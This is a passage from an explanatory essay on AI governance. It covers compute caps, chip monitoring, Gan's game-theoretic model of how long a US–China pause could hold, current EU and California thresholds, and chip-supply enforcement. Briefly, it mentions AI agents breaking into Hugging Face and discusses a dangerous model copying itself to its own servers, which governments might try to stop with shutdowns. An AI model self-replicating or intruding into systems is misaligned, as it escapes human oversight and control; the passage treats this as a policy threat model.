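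| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

Algorithmic progress weakens a compute cap most directly. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. A group with 16 unmonitored H100s can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, or about 1/200 of that. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the group could start a successful one-year training run in a little under five years. If it falls sixteenfold a year, the group could start one in under two years.

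Governments could respond by lowering both the cap and the number of chips people may keep unmonitored. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall below a single chip within three years. At the twentyfold rate that Scher estimated a month after the draft came out, it would have to fall that far in one year. Eventually the limit would reach ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor those, and they think nobody should.

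That is their main reason for restricting research, though they dislike the idea. Even a successful restriction can't make people forget methods that are already public. It would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, since there would be few human researchers to interview.

Chips are easier to control than ideas, but they spread too. Although most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, the cap's effectiveness depends on the absolute number of chips outside them, which can grow even while those chips' share of the total shrinks. Smugglers leave few records, and governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. In a table, Barnett rates losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, though he writes elsewhere in the paper that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

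*Distributed training* links many small clusters over the internet. If 100 groups with 16 H100s each could combine them without losing any speed, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in two years. The draft agreement forbids this, but violations would be hard to detect. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the unusual traffic such a project would create, though a competent group might be able to disguise it.

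### When the model already exists

If somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model despite the cap on training, governments have to control the chips that could run it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do great harm itself, help to build others that could, or become capable of either after modification.

Many owners of such a model would fall outside the draft agreement. The server with eight H200s described earlier can hold a trillion-parameter model, yet it has about half the computing speed allowed for an unmonitored cluster and slightly less than the allowed memory. Its owner could also retrain the model unsupervised with up to 10^22 FLOP. By the formula given earlier, training Qwen3-235B on another 10 million tokens takes about a ten-thousandth of that.

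Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because they thought the models of August 2025 were probably not capable enough to be dangerous in this way. That judgement is more than a year old, and agents have since broken into Hugging Face. Each new open release makes it more important that the judgement still holds, since nobody can recall weights once they are released.

A government could order the developer of an unreleased model to delete it, but other countries would have no way of knowing whether the developer had complied. There would be copies on the training chips and many saved checkpoints, and the developer would be well placed to hide one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He thinks governments would at least have to monitor what the developer ran from then on and watch for anyone moving the weights elsewhere. Even so, someone might have moved a copy before the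 monitoring began.

A dangerous model that could find its own servers and copy itself would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown as ways to stop such a model. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

He also admits that nobody can identify the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Governments may find out only after they have passed that point, so he wants them to act early.

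This argument applies equally well at any date, so it gives governments little help in deciding when a ban is worth the burden it imposes. It better supports the less burdensome steps that Barnett recommends now, such as having governments record where chips are and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These steps would keep a ban possible without committing anyone to it.

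### How long rivals could keep a pause

Suppose the US and China agree to stop. If one secretly resumes, the other has to find out and restart its own programme before the cheat overtakes it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a two-country model to study how long the other country would have to do this, and whether that is long enough to deter cheating.

One country leads and the other follows. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has discovered:

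follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader stops and these values stay constant, the follower catches up after:

T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

Copying slows down as there is less left to copy, so a leader six months ahead can stop for longer than six months before losing the lead. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither is a finding about China or any other actor. Gan then calculated that these figures imply copying accounts for about 81% of the follower's initial progress.

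When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme could go faster the longer the pause has lasted. A follower that starts cheating after one year catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.74 months. After two years, research is four times as fast as at the start of the pause, but the catch-up time has only about halved because extra chips don't speed up the copying.

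Whether a shorter warning time ruins the agreement depends on what each country stands to gain. Gan assigns these values:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Let m be the monthly rate at which monitoring would discover a secret programme, and w the number of months in which the discovery would still be useful. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that gets caught ends up in a race, because the other one restarts. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if:

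2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Pausing together raises each country's payoff by only 1.5 over racing, and monitoring lowers it by 27 × m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. With that much monitoring, w has to be at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

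If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. The calculation stops applying then because Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, which leaves a country that cheats too little time to overtake the leader before the leader restarts. The agreement itself doesn't collapse at that point. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. A two-month delay between discovering a breach and restarting shortens the original 18.9 months of cooperation to 10.9.

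More evenly matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't rely on copying would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

These dates come from assumed inputs, and Gan says they don't estimate how long a real treaty would last. He has no evidence for the values in the table or for the cost of monitoring. He also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive, although in his example the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. When he replaces his game's risks with the higher ones from the underlying scenario, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond isn't credible.

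The explanation for the shrinking window is more believable than any of the dates, because it assumes only that computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If that stopped the growth in computing power, the catch-up time would stop shrinking.

In this model, monitoring can also deter cheating without being likely to catch it in time. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence has only a 32% chance of doing so. That is enough to deter a government that weighs its gains as Gan supposes, but not one that is reckless or misjudges the odds. By his formula, a 95% chance would take about four and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

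Gan's model covers only two countries and leaves out companies and private owners of open models. In it, the country most tempted to cheat determines how much monitoring the pair needs, and the country with the least to gain determines how much monitoring they will pay for. Adding members would probably increase the monitoring needed and reduce the amount they will pay for.

### What governments require now

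Current laws that use compute thresholds require much less of developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need permission to train it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26 FLOP and relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

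The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. In California, a state department recommends updates each year from 2027, but they take effect only if legislators adopt them.

Regulators may feel pressure to raise these thresholds as more models pass 10^25 FLOP, because a higher number keeps the workload manageable and the focus on the frontier. If the concern is a fixed dangerous capability, that is the wrong direction. The number has to fall as methods improve, which increases the workload.

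In the EU, developers of open-weight models can skip certain documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. But even the full duties fall mainly on the developer, not on the people who download the model.

No international cap backs up these laws. The US and China reached a narrower understanding in 2024 about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues propose building on such steps. In their staged plan, the two governments first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then set up secure communication lines, share yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs. They agree to the cap only later. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to halt AI development.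 In 2026, Barnett still thought world leaders were unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections, though he points out that the US and the Soviet Union accepted invasive checks of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

### The price of a ban

Scher and colleagues list many of the drawbacks themselves. The world would go without the benefits of more capable general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. AI companies and their investors would lose money, the US would give up its technological lead, and inspections could expose trade or military secrets. Exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars would preserve some benefits, but not those that depend on better general models.

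The ban would also intrude on people who have done nothing dangerous. Inspectors could examine all the code and data behind a medium-sized training run. Governments would track where some researchers worked and make it illegal to teach or publish certain ideas. In the US, this might conflict with constitutional free speech protections. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb could have settled whether the government may treat privately developed knowledge as secret, but the government dropped the case.

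The US and China would hold most of the power, since they could change the treaty for everyone by agreeing between themselves. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it could face attack if others believed it was building superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues reply that the current path could concentrate power far more than the treaty would, because perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That is a serious answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is much less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, since the treaty's powers would begin immediately.

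The ban also might not work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. Scher and colleagues consider even one failure unacceptable for superintelligence, so a similar record would not meet their standard. The threat of force is also least convincing against the countries most able to break the ban, because those countries have nuclear weapons.

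### What a few chip suppliers make possible

The best reason to think enforcement could work is that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. Taiwan's TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and most AI chips probably come from two or three of its plants. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory these chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, but new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature.

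Inspectors could therefore watch a handful of factories and follow each new chip to a declared data centre. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence services could probably find those with as few as 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether the services could find one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Their own limit is 16, so enforcing it on small clusters would depend on sales records, mandatory reporting and informants.

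Concentrated supply makes it feasible to stop very large training runs, where new dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear first. It does little to stop someone from running a downloaded model on one server, and it helps less each year as smaller runs produce more capable models.

Better technology, such as chips that securely report their location and the kind of work they are doing, could make monitoring less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, it would be 9 to 243 times lower by the time the chips were ready.
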